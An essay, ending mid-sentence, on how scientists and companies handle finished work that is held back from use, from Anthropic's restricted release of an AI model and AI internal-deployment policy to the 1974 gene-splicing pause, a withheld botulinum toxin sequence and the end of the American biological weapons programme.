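# When scientists accept that finished work may never be deployed

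## What it means to finish work and not use it

Scientists and engineers sometimes finish work that then goes unused, such as a weapon that has passed its tests, a drug, a modified organism, a cipher or an AI model. Sometimes the builders decide to hold it back, and sometimes a government or an employer decides for them. Either way, the builders know that it works and that it may never be used. Some teams accept this, some fight it, and others obey but resent it.

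The question is now a practical one for the companies that train the most capable AI models, because several have promised to withhold a model if it proves too dangerous. In April 2026, Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, held back Claude Mythos Preview from general sale. According to its system card (the safety document a company publishes about a model), the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own. Anthropic gave it to a small number of partners for defensive security work. By then, the company's own staff had been using the model for more than a month.

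Any such case raises three questions: whether the work was finished, who made the decision, and whether the builders agreed or merely obeyed. For Mythos Preview, the first two are fairly easy to answer. The model ran and did useful work, and the company made the decision itself. The third is harder, since a company's document gives the company's view, which its engineers may not have shared.

### Four kinds of restraint

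In *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay for the law blog Verfassungsblog, AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas defines restraint as a decision to hold back indefinitely from the development, "or at least deployment", of a technology. This definition covers both not developing a technology and developing it but not deploying it, which require very different things of the people involved.

People can decline to start. Edward Teller, the American physicist, had plans for a 10-gigaton bomb, some 670,000 times the size of the Hiroshima explosion, and it stayed on the drawing board. People can also finish and not publish, like a mathematician who finds a way to break a common cipher and tells only those who maintain it. They can finish and not use, as when a tested weapon goes into a store and then to the scrapyard. Or they can use the work only in a restricted way, which is what Anthropic did. (The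 edges blur. For a scientific paper, publication is the use. A stored bomb that frightens an enemy is arguably doing its job.)

Restraint is hardest once the work is finished, and simple arithmetic explains much of why. Suppose a project costs 40 and has an even chance of working. If it works and people use it, it brings a benefit of 100 and an expected harm of *H*. Before anyone starts, the project is worth ½(100 − *H*) − 40, which is negative if *H* is more than 20. Once the project has worked, the 40 is already spent and there is no longer a chance of failure. Using it is now worth 100 − *H*, so holding back makes sense only if *H* is more than 100. An expected harm of 50 would have been enough reason not to start the project, but it is not enough reason to leave the finished work unused.

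Someone who ignores what they have already spent, as economics textbooks advise, gets exactly the result in this example, so nobody in it commits the sunk-cost fallacy. Real builders are also swayed by the years they have spent, and they have seen the benefit themselves, while the harm is often still a forecast.

Past cases of restraint suggest the same. Maas's list of features that seem to have helped actors hold back voluntarily includes long development roadmaps with an uncertain payoff and a lack of profitable uses along the way, neither of which applies once the work is finished.

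Scientists cannot always stop earlier, because some dangers only become apparent once the work is finished. Anthropic saw early signs in training that Mythos Preview would be a strong model in general, but it says that testing demonstrated the leap in hacking ability. Finished work also needs guarding in a way that an abandoned plan mostly does not, and people have to keep deciding not to use it. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, warns that once a company had built a catastrophically dangerous model, nobody could verify that it had been deleted.

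### Acceptance and compliance

Builders *accept* a decision not to deploy their work when they regard it as legitimate and keep to it without anyone forcing them. They *comply* when they obey it, whatever they think of it. Builders can accept a decision they disagree with. An engineer may believe that a product is safe and still think the regulator had the right to refuse it. Outsiders cannot tell acceptance from compliance while the decision is enforced, but they can when the inspector leaves, the law lapses or a rival offers a job.

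Several sorts of evidence can help to tell them apart, and each has a weakness.

- **Votes** are the most direct, provided people cast them freely and before the matter is settled. Biologists voted at the Asilomar conference in 1975 on limits to their own gene-splicing experiments.
- **Petitions** prove that some people cared enough to sign, as some of the atomic bomb's builders did in 1945 to urge limits on its use. The missing signatures prove little, since a colleague may have agreed and kept quiet, or never seen the sheet.
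- **Resignations** cost the person something, which makes them credible. But people leave for mixed reasons, and each departure makes the remaining staff look more contented than the original team was.
- **Leaks** reveal that at least one person rejected the decision or the secrecy around it. Silence means much less where a leaker would go to prison.
- **Later testimony** comes when the pressure is off, and also when hindsight has done its work. A builder whose weapon has since become infamous has every reason to remember having had doubts.

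What builders do after a ban ends is usually the best evidence of whether they had accepted it or only complied with it. If they leave the work where it is, they had probably accepted the ban, but if they use their knowledge to build the same thing for their next employer, they had only been complying.

### How an AI model gets from training to its users

A company first trains a model by running a very large amount of text and other data through a neural network, then trains it further to shape its behaviour. The result is a set of numbers that the company can copy and run, so the work can count as finished quite early. The company's staff then use the model internally, for instance to write code or do research. A restricted release gives access to selected outside users, and a general release offers the model to any customer. By April 2026, Mythos Preview had gone through every stage except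 general release. Anthropic first held a 24-hour review to check that the model would not damage the company's own systems, then opened an early version to wide internal use on 24 February, and later gave the partners access.

A company that uses a model internally doesn't have to release it. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, points out that internal use can be a stage before release or can last for a model's whole life. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before the public saw it. A company may also pause internal use when a model that looked finished turns out to need more work. In July 2026 OpenAI reported, in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, that it had paused access to a model trained for long tasks after limited internal use exposed new kinds of failure that its tests had missed.

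Deployment ordinarily means putting finished work, such as a bomb or a drug, to its intended use outside the group that made it. AI companies use the word more loosely. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides a model's life into research, "internal deployment" and "external deployment". Charlotte Stix and colleagues found in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) that in most cases "deploy" could be read more broadly than public or commercial release, and that some definitions explicitly included internal use. So whether a promise not to deploy a model stops the company from using it depends on the definition.

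The stages also overlap. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* counts a model as internally deployed if it does sensitive work inside the company, such as AI research or producing training data, even when customers can use it too (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026).

A company may use a model internally all day while withholding it from release. Most of the older cases have no good equivalent; a stored bomb, for example, is not in use. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, describe an internally used system as one that performs tasks and generates value, but only within the organisation that made it. It also produces no user reports, press coverage or scrutiny from competitors. An outsider who hears that a company has "held back" a model therefore knows rather little about what the company has given up.

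A conditional deployment commitment is a company's promise not to deploy a model unless the model meets stated conditions. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 is typical. It rules out deploying a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous ability until safeguards "sufficiently" minimise the risk. Under that framework, the company itself judged what was sufficient. An internal group made recommendations, OpenAI's leadership could approve or reject them, and a board committee provided oversight. Some promises also cover development. In one that the UK government announced at the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies undertook not to develop a model at all in extreme cases.

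A company can also withhold a model when no promise requires it to. Anthropic states in its system card that its decision not to make Mythos Preview generally available did not stem from the requirements of its safety policy. The decision is evidence that a company will sometimes hold a model back on its own judgment, but only weak evidence that a company will do so to keep an earlier promise.

### Why the record is hard to read

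Past cases can't easily settle these questions, because undeployed technologies leave few traces. Maas argues that people remember frightening new weapons and failed arms control treaties, while the things nobody built end up as footnotes. Any list of cases includes only publicly documented ones, so it is probably an undercount.

Observers also misread why states give up promising technologies. They tend to assume that the technology could never have worked and that the state would otherwise have raced for it. Sometimes they are right, but in other cases Maas finds infighting, political instability or diplomatic haggling, and in a few, real concern about risk, treaty commitments or public pressure.

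Finished work that goes unused is also undercounted, though for somewhat different reasons. A completed weapon leaves more evidence than an idea does, including budgets, test reports, and people who remember it. But it is also more likely to be secret, and its builders may be legally barred from discussing it for decades. Such cases become public late, often through the people with the strongest interest in how the story is told.

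The opposite bias deserves at least as much suspicion. A failed product can be presented afterwards as restraint, since "we chose not to" sounds better than "it did not work" or "nobody wanted it". Maas's own examples are open to this doubt. The essay attributes the early decline of electric cars to buyers coming to see petrol cars as more masculine, but the batteries of the time were also a serious handicap. It includes Project Excalibur, an American scheme for a missile-defence laser powered by a nuclear explosion, among the projects that the United States gave up over risks and treaty commitments, but Excalibur's designers never got it to work as a weapon. A company with a costly or disappointing AI model would have the same temptation to claim restraint, especially since "too dangerous to release" flatters its engineers.

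A list by the research group AI Impacts gives some idea of how little of the evidence bears on finished work. For its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, the group looks for cases in which someone could have expected large gains from a technology but passed them up out of concern for harm to others. The resulting page, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, had seventeen entries when AI Impacts last changed it in October 2023, and the group had investigated three of them.

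| Investigated case | Estimated value forgone | What people held back from |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Experiments needed before anyone could use it |
| Vaccine challenge trials, which infect volunteers on purpose | $1–10 trillion and 100,000 to 1 million lives, for COVID-19 | Running the trials |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year | Building plants, or keeping them running |

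Nuclear power is the only case involving a technology that plainly worked, but the milestones AI Impacts gives for it are a cancelled American plant, an Italian referendum and Germany's decision to shut down its reactors. Governments and voters made those choices about an industry already in operation, so they are little evidence of whether the engineers accepted those choices.

Among the fourteen entries that AI Impacts has not investigated, perhaps three could include finished work that its makers had to leave unused: genetically modified organisms in some countries, nuclear explosives for construction, and various weapons. Others, such as airships and the ozone-destroying chlorofluorocarbons, were used for years before people gave them up. Excalibur is also on this list, but AI Impacts puts it under other failures to pursue one's own gain rather than under resisted temptations, so two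 groups of researchers who were both looking for restraint classify the project differently.

In comments on an online forum, Maas mentioned a longer list of about 160 candidate cases, many of which still need investigation. The list includes "post-development abandonment" as well as delay and restraint. Maas sorts restraint by whether one actor decided on it alone, several actors coordinated it, or someone imposed it from outside. These categories identify who made the decision, but not whether the builders agreed with it.

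Both collections also select on the outcome, because they include only cases in which somebody held back. To learn how *often* finished work stays unused when people want it held back, one would also need the cases in which they argued for restraint and lost, which neither collection is designed to include. Maas may be right that the record of restraint is better than rational self-interest would predict, but much of that record concerns things that nobody finished. The history of finished work offers a small number of episodes in which the builders' conduct is at least partly on record, and these can be examined one at a time.

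### Four explanations

There are four competing explanations of why builders accept or refuse a decision not to use their finished work. The first is that professional duty is enough: scientists will hold back dangerous work because the norms of their profession require it, even when nobody forces them to. The second is that restraint lasts only where someone other than the builders and their employer has the power to forbid use. The third is that people will accept non-use when their pay, credit and careers do not depend on the work being deployed. The fourth is that finished work gets used sooner or later, whatever its builders think, because its existence creates pressure to use it, and duty, authority and pay can only delay that use.

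## The view that professional duty is enough

The belief that scientists will hold back dangerous work because their profession expects it rests largely on one episode in biology. In July 1974, eleven American molecular biologists asked colleagues worldwide to put off certain gene-splicing experiments. No law backed the request, but biologists kept to it, as far as the public record shows. Paul Berg, the Stanford biochemist who led the group, stressed in a 2008 essay for *Nature* that scientists had raised the alarm, not politicians, religious groups or journalists. Maxine Singer, another biochemist, helped Berg organise the conference that followed. Twenty years later, Berg and Singer (1995) concluded in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that scientists had "benefitted from their forthrightness and prudent actions in the face of uncertainty".

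The case for relying on professional duty is that specialists usually see a danger well before legislators do. Scientists also need their colleagues' good opinion, because colleagues referee their papers and review their grants, so a request from respected people in the field can achieve much of what a law would.

AI Impacts came to a similar view from its studies of geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine trials. In a summary of them, *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, Korzekwa (2023) judged that scientific communities have "particularly high leverage" over a technology in its early stages. Politicians and the public tend to defer to what they take to be the official scientific view, and the communities are small enough for a few prestigious people to sway them. But one person may also be enough to end a taboo. Korzekwa credits the editor of a major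 climate journal with breaking the taboo on geoengineering research, after which the number of papers grew more than twentyfold in two years. Korzekwa admits to writing with more confidence than the evidence warrants, and the finding may not apply to finished work because it concerns a technology's early stages.

### The pause of 1974

Berg had already given up a planned experiment once. In the early 1970s his laboratory was joining bacterial genes to the DNA of SV40, a virus that can cause tumours in rodents. In June 1971 Robert Pollack, a biologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, telephoned to ask why Berg also planned to put SV40 DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Pollack had no authority over Berg. According to *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025), Berg at first dismissed the worry, then talked it over with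 friends and colleagues, and dropped the experiment a few months later. The sacrifice was manageable because he continued the work that really interested him, joining bacterial genes to the virus, and that work contributed to a Nobel Prize in 1980.

By the summer of 1973, Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and others had put a gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*, where it worked and copied itself. Several biologists who heard about this at a conference asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the Academy's president turned to Berg. The result was a letter in *Science* on 26 July 1974. In it, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists to defer two types of experiment:

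- giving bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, where those strains did not already have it;
- joining DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria.

They asked scientists only to take care with other animal DNA. They also asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of this research, to set up an advisory committee. They called for an international meeting early the next year. They conceded that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk", and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen.

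The signatories included James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, and Cohen and Boyer, whose own experiments had prompted the alarm. The obvious objection to the episode is that it mostly stopped work nobody had done. The signatories asked colleagues "not to initiate" the experiments, which is much easier to ask than leaving a tested weapon in storage. A defender can reply that the *method* was finished, and that Cohen and Boyer knew it worked when they signed a letter limiting what they could do with it. That is fair up to a point, but they remained free to use the method for everything outside the two categories.

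The pause lasted about seven months, until the conference met in late February 1975. Berg and Singer write that it was "universally observed", and the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* repeats the phrase. It also calls the pause the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science, though physicists had tried to keep fission results out of the journals in 1939 and 1940. Berg and Singer were hardly neutral, but their claim that everyone observed the pause is plausible for university science. A biologist who ran a forbidden experiment could get credit only by publishing it, which would have exposed the breach.

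That reasoning fails for anyone who doesn't want credit. Cobb notes that the Soviet Union had launched a secret programme to develop biological weapons with recombinant DNA even before the conference. Western scientists could not have known whether their Soviet colleagues ran any of the deferred experiments during those seven months.

Scientists could also observe the pause without agreeing with it. Berg and Singer themselves recall "widespread consternation" about the restrictions and the way the group had announced them. Watson signed the letter but was arguing against the pause by the time of the conference, and later called it "a silly emotional response", according to the magazine *Distillations*. Others had objected to safety precautions even earlier. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, quotes Francis Black of Yale telling a 1973 meeting on laboratory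 hazards that safety measures would mean fewer grants and slower progress, and that cancer researchers ought to accept some risk.

The motives of junior scientists are the hardest to judge. Yi traces experiments that two graduate students in Berg's laboratory, Janet Mertz and John Morrow, planned, carried out and in some cases abandoned. When a professor chooses to give up an experiment, a student who stops work on it may only be complying. Sydney Brenner, another of the conference's organisers, said a year later that "pretty old people" had done the real discussing while the graduate students kept quiet.

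### From a pause to a set of rules

About 150 scientists, joined by several lawyers and 16 journalists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether to end the pause and, if so, on what terms. They had very little data. They decided to let most of the work go ahead, provided that the strength of the containment matched the estimated risk (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975, *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*).

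| Estimated risk | Typical experiment | Containment |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Combining DNA from bacteria that already swap genes in nature | Lab coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Combining DNA from bacteria that do not ordinarily swap genes | Staff-only access, no pipetting by mouth, safety cabinets for work that produces aerosols |
| Moderate | Copying DNA from animal viruses, mammals or birds | Gloves, negative air pressure, bacteria or carrier DNA that spread poorly outside the laboratory |
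| High | Work that could produce a severely harmful organism | Air locks, showers on leaving, filtered or incinerated exhaust air, rigorously tested weakened bacteria |
| Too serious for existing containment | Copying toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous microbes; large cultures that could make harmful products | None; scientists should defer the work |

The weakened bacteria were an especially clever part of the scheme. Air locks and filters can fail, but a microbe that cannot survive outside the laboratory is much less dangerous if it escapes. At the meeting, participants realised they could breed such strains themselves and agreed to share them freely. A biologist impatient to do a restricted experiment now had a reason to help make it safe.

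The recommendations went to an NIH committee, which issued formal guidelines in July 1976. The committee assigned each type of experiment a level of physical containment, from P1 (ordinary good practice) to P4 (the precautions used for the most dangerous known pathogens), and a level of biological containment, from EK1 to EK3. EK1 meant a standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*. EK2 required a strain in which no more than about one bacterium in 100 million could be expected to survive outside the laboratory, and EK3 required researchers to confirm the safety of such a strain by feeding it to animals.

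The guidelines included a procedure for changing them, and the NIH relaxed them as evidence accumulated. By 1995, according to Berg and Singer, scientists had done millions of experiments with no documented harm to public health. Most of the work was unregulated by then, and students at good high schools were doing some of it. This could mean that self-restraint worked or that the danger had been imaginary. Either way, nobody had to follow a burdensome restriction for long after the reason for it had gone.

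A more cynical account is that the biologists were protecting themselves from Congress. Berg and Singer give this some support. They recall that scientists feared "debilitating restrictions or even prohibitions", and they list the absence of restrictive national legislation as one of the benefits of acting early. Federal, state and local legislators proposed various controls during the 1970s, but according to the National Library of Medicine none became law.

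Most of the fight with legislators came after the conference, which counts against this as an explanation of the pause itself. But biologists already had grounds to expect trouble. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* (2025), a history of the German and American debates, shows that "human genetic engineering" was a familiar and rather sinister phrase in the press by the early 1970s. Biologists also had a more immediate reason to pause. If one of these microbes turned out to be dangerous, the people in the laboratory would probably catch it first, and Berg had held off in 1971 partly because nobody could rule out a risk to the laboratory's own staff. Since duty and self-interest both gave them reason to pause, it is hard to tell how much duty would have achieved by itself.

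The threat of losing funding further complicates the later years. The National Library of Medicine attributes the guidelines' success to scientists' sense of obligation and their habit of taking guidance from NIH committees, but also to the NIH's power to withhold funds. Scientists' sense of duty operated without formal enforcement only from July 1974 to July 1976. For most of that time, restraint meant following the conference's recommendations, which allowed most experiments, rather than stopping work.

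### What the meeting left out

The organisers kept the agenda narrow. Opening the conference, David Baltimore called recombinant DNA "possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare" and then said the meeting was not designed to deal with that question. One working group had written a call for an international treaty against genetically altered weapons, but the organisers left it out of the draft that participants voted on. Berg instead proposed the vaguer statement that some experiments should not be done at all with the containment then available, and it passed with only a few dissenters.

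Berg and Singer say the omission of ethical and legal questions was deliberate, because time was short and applications such as altering human genes were too speculative to discuss usefully. This is a reasonable defence for human genetics but a poor one for weapons, given what Baltimore had just told the participants. A better defence is that governments had already agreed to ban biological weapons in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which came into force a month after the conference. An official from the US arms control agency told Baltimore that the treaty covered new kinds of biological weapon. But anyone who makes this defence is treating weapons as a matter for states, and so concedes that the profession's sense of duty was not enough for the most dangerous use.

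Reassessments for the fiftieth anniversary have also questioned whom the conference represented. Cobb finds that Berg seems to have chosen most of the participants personally, and that most molecular biologists took no part in the debate. Cobb also notes the absence of Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist and leading campaigner against biological weapons. The radical group Science for the People submitted a document but sent nobody; one member said that a lone left-winger among 150 scientists would have been "a set-up". The votes at Asilomar are therefore good evidence that the participants accepted the rules, but weaker evidence that the profession as a whole did.

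Hurlbut (2025) argues in *Taking responsibility* that the legacy of this "near-mythic" meeting lies less in its rules than in its model of scientists governing themselves. According to InsideHook's *Revisiting the Conference That Shaped Genetic Engineering*, Berg doubted in his 2008 essay that such a meeting could happen again.

### The withheld botulinum sequence

A smaller case from 2013 avoids the main weakness of the 1974 pause, because the work was finished. Researchers, most of them at the California Department of Public Health, had studied a case of infant botulism and found what they took to be the first new type of botulinum toxin in over forty years. The toxin causes paralysis, and in their tests none of the seven available antitoxins neutralised it. They published two papers in the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* but left out the gene sequence, which the journal would normally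 have required them to deposit in a public database. According to CIDRAP's *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details*, a news report from a University of Minnesota research centre, the researchers proposed withholding it. The plan was to publish the sequence once an effective antitoxin existed.

The journal's editors wrote that the authors had received government approval. George Korch, an official at the US health department, corrected them in a letter to the journal, *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin* (2014). He wrote that officials had spoken to the senior author, Stephen Arnon, but had not seen the manuscripts and had no authority to approve or block them. The government also had not recommended withholding the sequence or set any conditions. The authors had therefore set their own release condition, with the journal's consent, so they clearly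 agreed with it. Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues (2013), in *Redaction of Sensitive Data in the Publication of Dual Use Research*, knew of no earlier life-science paper that had left out data over security concerns. They praised the decision to withhold the sequence, but asked who would have access to it in the meantime and whether the secrecy had an end date.

The condition was met sooner than anyone had expected, when scientists at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the University of Wisconsin found that an existing antitoxin worked. In December, Connecticut Public (2014) broadcast the CDC's explanation that the national stockpile already contained antibodies against the toxin. The sequence came out the same month, fourteen months after the original papers. CIDRAP later reported that scientists at the Food and Drug Administration, rather than the California team,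 had published it after consulting the CDC. Susan Maslanka, who led the CDC study, guessed that the California team had got a different result because it had used an older and possibly weaker antitoxin.

So the danger was smaller than the authors had believed, and their caution may have delayed that finding. The radio station KNKX (2014) reported that Arnon had shut out government laboratories and other botulinum experts. Andreas Rummel, a researcher in Hannover who asked repeatedly for the sequence, was told to search online for Iran and botulinum toxin. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, object that restricting access also limited how many groups could work on a treatment.

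Paul Keim, a geneticist and former chair of the US government's biosecurity advisory board, credited the California team with a "culture of responsibility" but argued that it could have shared the sequence confidentially with vetted laboratories. By contrast, Ron Fouchier, whose own bird flu research had caused a dispute over publication, told Branswell, for an article in *Scientific American*, that the team could simply have waited for an antitoxin before publishing anything.

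Keim's criticism is more serious. The authors controlled both the secret and the material others needed to test whether secrecy was still necessary. Their condition was clear and they kept to it, but someone else had to do the test that satisfied it.

### Where duty should be enough

Professional duty is most likely to be enough where peers can see a violation. Biologists in 1974 worked in open laboratories and wanted to publish, so anyone who committed a breach would have lost the respect that made the work worth doing. In a secret programme, the only colleagues who know about the work are usually taking part in it. AI may also be hard to monitor because, as Korzekwa points out, a data centre training a new model can look much like one updating a search engine.

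Restraint is also likely to last longer when scientists expect it to end soon. The 1974 letter came with a promise of a meeting within months, yet one of its signatories had turned against the pause before the meeting ended. Neither case is much evidence of whether scientists would give up finished work permanently because their colleagues asked them to.

Finally, someone has to be able to meet the condition. Biologists knew how to breed a weaker bacterium, and the CDC knew how to test an antitoxin in mice. Where nobody knows what would make the work safe, "not yet" becomes hard to tell from "never". If the view is right, colleagues who accepted "not yet" will then start to argue about "never".

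## The view that someone outside must hold the decision

If colleagues cannot agree on whether deployment has been delayed or ruled out for good, on this view someone other than the builders and their employers should decide. Builders who restrain themselves can reopen the question whenever they like, and they usually have the most to gain from doing so.

A refusal from outside may also be easier to accept. A scientist who shelves her own work has to keep believing that nobody should use it, even when her grant runs out or a rival publishes. If a regulator refuses it, she can disagree and still move on to other work. The refusal usually binds her competitors too, so obeying it doesn't give them an advantage.

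In *We've Been Here Before*, a book chapter about managing AI, the historians Marc Aidinoff and David Kaiser argue that technical experts can never earn lasting public trust in a new technology through self-policing alone. They draw on the histories of nuclear weapons, biotechnology and the polygraph.

In spring 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled to New York, asked colleagues to stop publishing on nuclear fission. Some refused. Szilard then suggested that they submit papers as usual, to record who had discovered what, and that editors hold back the dangerous ones. Some journals agreed, but nobody could enforce it. In the Soviet Union, Igor Kurchatov and other physicists noticed that papers on fission were becoming scarce in the *Physical Review*, took this as confirmation that a weapon was possible, and pressed their government harder to act.

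The biologists of 1974 did better, but Aidinoff and Kaiser treat their pause as a small part of a longer process. On the evening in June 1976 when the NIH guidelines came out, Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, opened a public hearing on gene splicing at Harvard and MIT. A local review board then held public meetings twice a week through the autumn, knowing that the city might ban the research if it could not agree on acceptable rules. The board asked for a biohazards committee and regular inspections, going further than the NIH, and the city council passed an ordinance in February 1977. At least one of the controls that legislators proposed in the 1970s therefore became law, contrary to the National Library of Medicine's account. Cambridge later became a centre of the biotechnology industry, which suggests that researchers could work under rules they had not written.

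The polygraph fits the argument less well. John Larson, a police officer and physiology student, was eager to use his version in 1921, so the case cannot show that self-restraint fails. It is better evidence of the limits of an outside decision. American judges were reluctant to admit polygraph results from the 1920s onwards, but they had no say over hiring. By 1983, according to a congressional advisory office, employers outside the federal government were giving more than a million tests a year.

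Aidinoff and Kaiser are arguing about what deserves the public's trust, not whether builders will accept a refusal. They also don't think an authority deserves trust merely because it is outside. After the war, the American government took control of nuclear information, and the FBI and a congressional committee targeted scientists who had campaigned on nuclear policy. Officials often denied the scientists' lawyers access to relevant information on grounds of national security. They call this history "a cautionary tale of bureaucratic overreach and political abuse" in *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, a shorter version of the chapter for the magazine *Issues in Science and Technology*. They want oversight that includes non-experts and is regularly reviewed. The American biological weapons programme, by contrast, ended when one man made a decision on private advice.

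### The end of the American biological weapons programme

President Franklin Roosevelt approved the programme in 1942, when the British feared a German germ attack. From 1943 the army ran it from Camp Detrick, later Fort Detrick, in Maryland. After the war, fear of the Soviet Union kept it going. According to the PBS documentary *The Living Weapon*, researchers released stand-in bacteria over American cities to see how they spread, and exposed military volunteers to diseases they were expected to recover from. In 1965 they held large open-air trials on monkeys in the Pacific.

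By 1969 the work was finished in the ordinary sense. In *Dr. Matthew Meselson*, a PBS interview, the Harvard biologist describes weapons that the United States had "developed and standardized", meaning that they were ready for use. *Biological warfare*, a book review in *Issues in Science and Technology*, says Nixon ended the programme just when it had "finally reached fruition after 25 years of effort". Sceptics thought the researchers had oversold their Pacific results, but Bill Patrick, a microbiologist at Detrick, was still calling one of the agents "a terrific, very effective weapon system" decades later.

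The profession was unlikely to stop this work by itself. Vogel, in a doctoral dissertation on the scientists around Detrick, describes the programme as "heavily intertwined with the civilian microbiologist community", some of whose most prominent members had organised the wartime research. So the eminent colleagues whose disapproval might have mattered were often its founders or advisers. Ira Baldwin, the wartime scientific director, had Quaker roots and struggled over whether to take the job, but he took it and worked quickly. Jeanne Guillemin, a sociologist interviewed for *The Living Weapon*, said that people in these programmes convinced themselves that their country might not survive without the work.

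Meselson came to the subject from outside. In 1963, as a summer consultant to the government's new arms control agency, he toured Detrick and asked an officer why the army wanted biological weapons. The officer said they would be cheaper than nuclear weapons. Meselson thought this was the best possible reason to give them up, because a country that could afford nuclear weapons had every interest in keeping mass destruction expensive. In Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, an interview he gave at 94, he recalls making this argument to officials and congressional staff for years, at first with little effect.

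By 1969 protesters were objecting to American tear gas and defoliants in Vietnam, and the press had linked the deaths of some 6,000 sheep in Utah to an army nerve gas test. In May Henry Kissinger, President Richard Nixon's national security adviser and a friend of Meselson's from Harvard, ordered a review of policy on chemical and biological weapons. Nixon's advisers argued that germ weapons did not keep well, depended on the weather and might get out of control. Meselson sent Kissinger a paper arguing that germ weapons served the same purpose as nuclear weapons and were easier for poorer countries to make. On 25 November Nixon renounced all biological weapons and limited the remaining research to defence.

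That left toxins, which are poisons made by living things, though chemists can make some of them too. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the option of using them. The State Department wanted to give them all up, and the defence secretary favoured keeping those that chemists had made. Kissinger recommended this compromise in his paper to Nixon, according to Meselson, who had written in favour of giving up all toxins. Nixon gave them all up in February 1970.

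Meselson says Kissinger later told him that only one part of his paper had mattered to the president, a section on presidential credibility. In it, Meselson borrowed a *Washington Post* writer's question about how a president could renounce nerve gas and then accept botulism. The story flatters Meselson, and the interview contains errors, such as placing Ronald Reagan in the missile-defence debates of Nixon's time. Still, if he had invented the story to seem important, he would probably have credited his main argument, which he calls unbeatable, rather than a borrowed line. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, notes that neither Nixon nor Kissinger mentions the 1969 decision in his memoirs, so there is little from the American leaders to check the story against.

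Nixon was not really an outsider, either, because he commanded the army, which employed Detrick's scientists. He also had a political interest in the decision. Martin Furmanski, a pathologist interviewed for *The Living Weapon*, called it "an easy bone to throw to his critics". But Nixon had not spent his career on germ weapons, and he could give them up with little loss because he was keeping the nuclear ones.

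### What became of the scientists

The United States destroyed its stockpile over the next three years, but the laboratories and their staff remained. In 1972 Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office, compared the two main sites in *Problems Associated With Converting Defense Research Facilities To Meet Different Needs*.

The biological complex at Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas had about 300 staff. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked for the site in January 1971 because it needed somewhere to run long studies of food and drug safety, and it planned to keep every scientist. Finding a new use for Fort Detrick was much harder. It had 1,792 civilian staff in November 1969, and no agency wanted the whole site. The federal health department showed early interest, but it had no firm plan or money for one and disliked the association with germ warfare. Detrick's scientists suggested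 peaceful uses for their equipment, such as studying how respiratory diseases spread.

In March 1971 Senator Charles Mathias of Maryland urged Nixon to turn Fort Detrick over to cancer research. The National Cancer Institute's *Proposal to Convert Fort Detrick to a Cancer Research Facility* (2021) reproduces his letter and letters of support from cancer specialists. Nixon announced the conversion that October, with a private contractor to run the research. By December only 570 of the original staff remained, 147 of them in the research programmes. The conversion saved the laboratories, but the GAO concluded that most of Detrick's "unique scientific and professional staff" were no longer available.

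Few of them left a public record of what they thought. In March 1970, one federal scientist in Frederick, the town beside the base, wrote in a private letter that the whole business was frightening. The scientist complained that the United States was disarming without any assurance about the Soviet Union, and that the government had announced a policy without planning how to carry it out. A colleague, perhaps the country's leading specialist in large-scale tissue culture, enjoyed laboratory work and would probably have kept his job, but had just left for a desk job elsewhere. The letter writer seems to have regretted stopping, or at least stopping in this way, rather than having built the weapons, and objected less to who had decided than to the lack of controls and a plan.

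Patrick stayed on and did defensive work. City Journal's *Mr. Bio Defense* describes how he later advised the FBI on the anthrax attacks of 2001. Others kept quiet. In The Seattle Times' *From dart guns to germ aerosols, U.S. Army researched biowarfare* (2004), an account of a secretive division at Detrick, the division's last chief, Andrew Cowan Jr., would say only, "I just don't give interviews on that subject." Most of the recorded relief came from people who had opposed the programme, such as Meselson, who called the decision historic.

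This makes it hard to say how many of the scientists accepted the decision. They had been trained not to talk about their work, and the ban never lapsed, so they were never free to resume it. Patrick's career at least shows that a man could remain proud of a weapon and spend the rest of his working life defending people against it.

### The Soviet programme

The letter writer was right to worry about the Soviet Union, which signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded its own programme. Much of the work took place under Biopreparat, whose public business was making medicines. Kanatjan Alibekov, the subject of Frontline's *Dr. Kanatjan Alibekov*, was its first deputy director from 1988 until 1992, when he left for the United States. He changed his name to Ken Alibek, and American officials had Bill Patrick debrief him, as the two men recall in NOVA's *Interviews with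 Biowarriors*.

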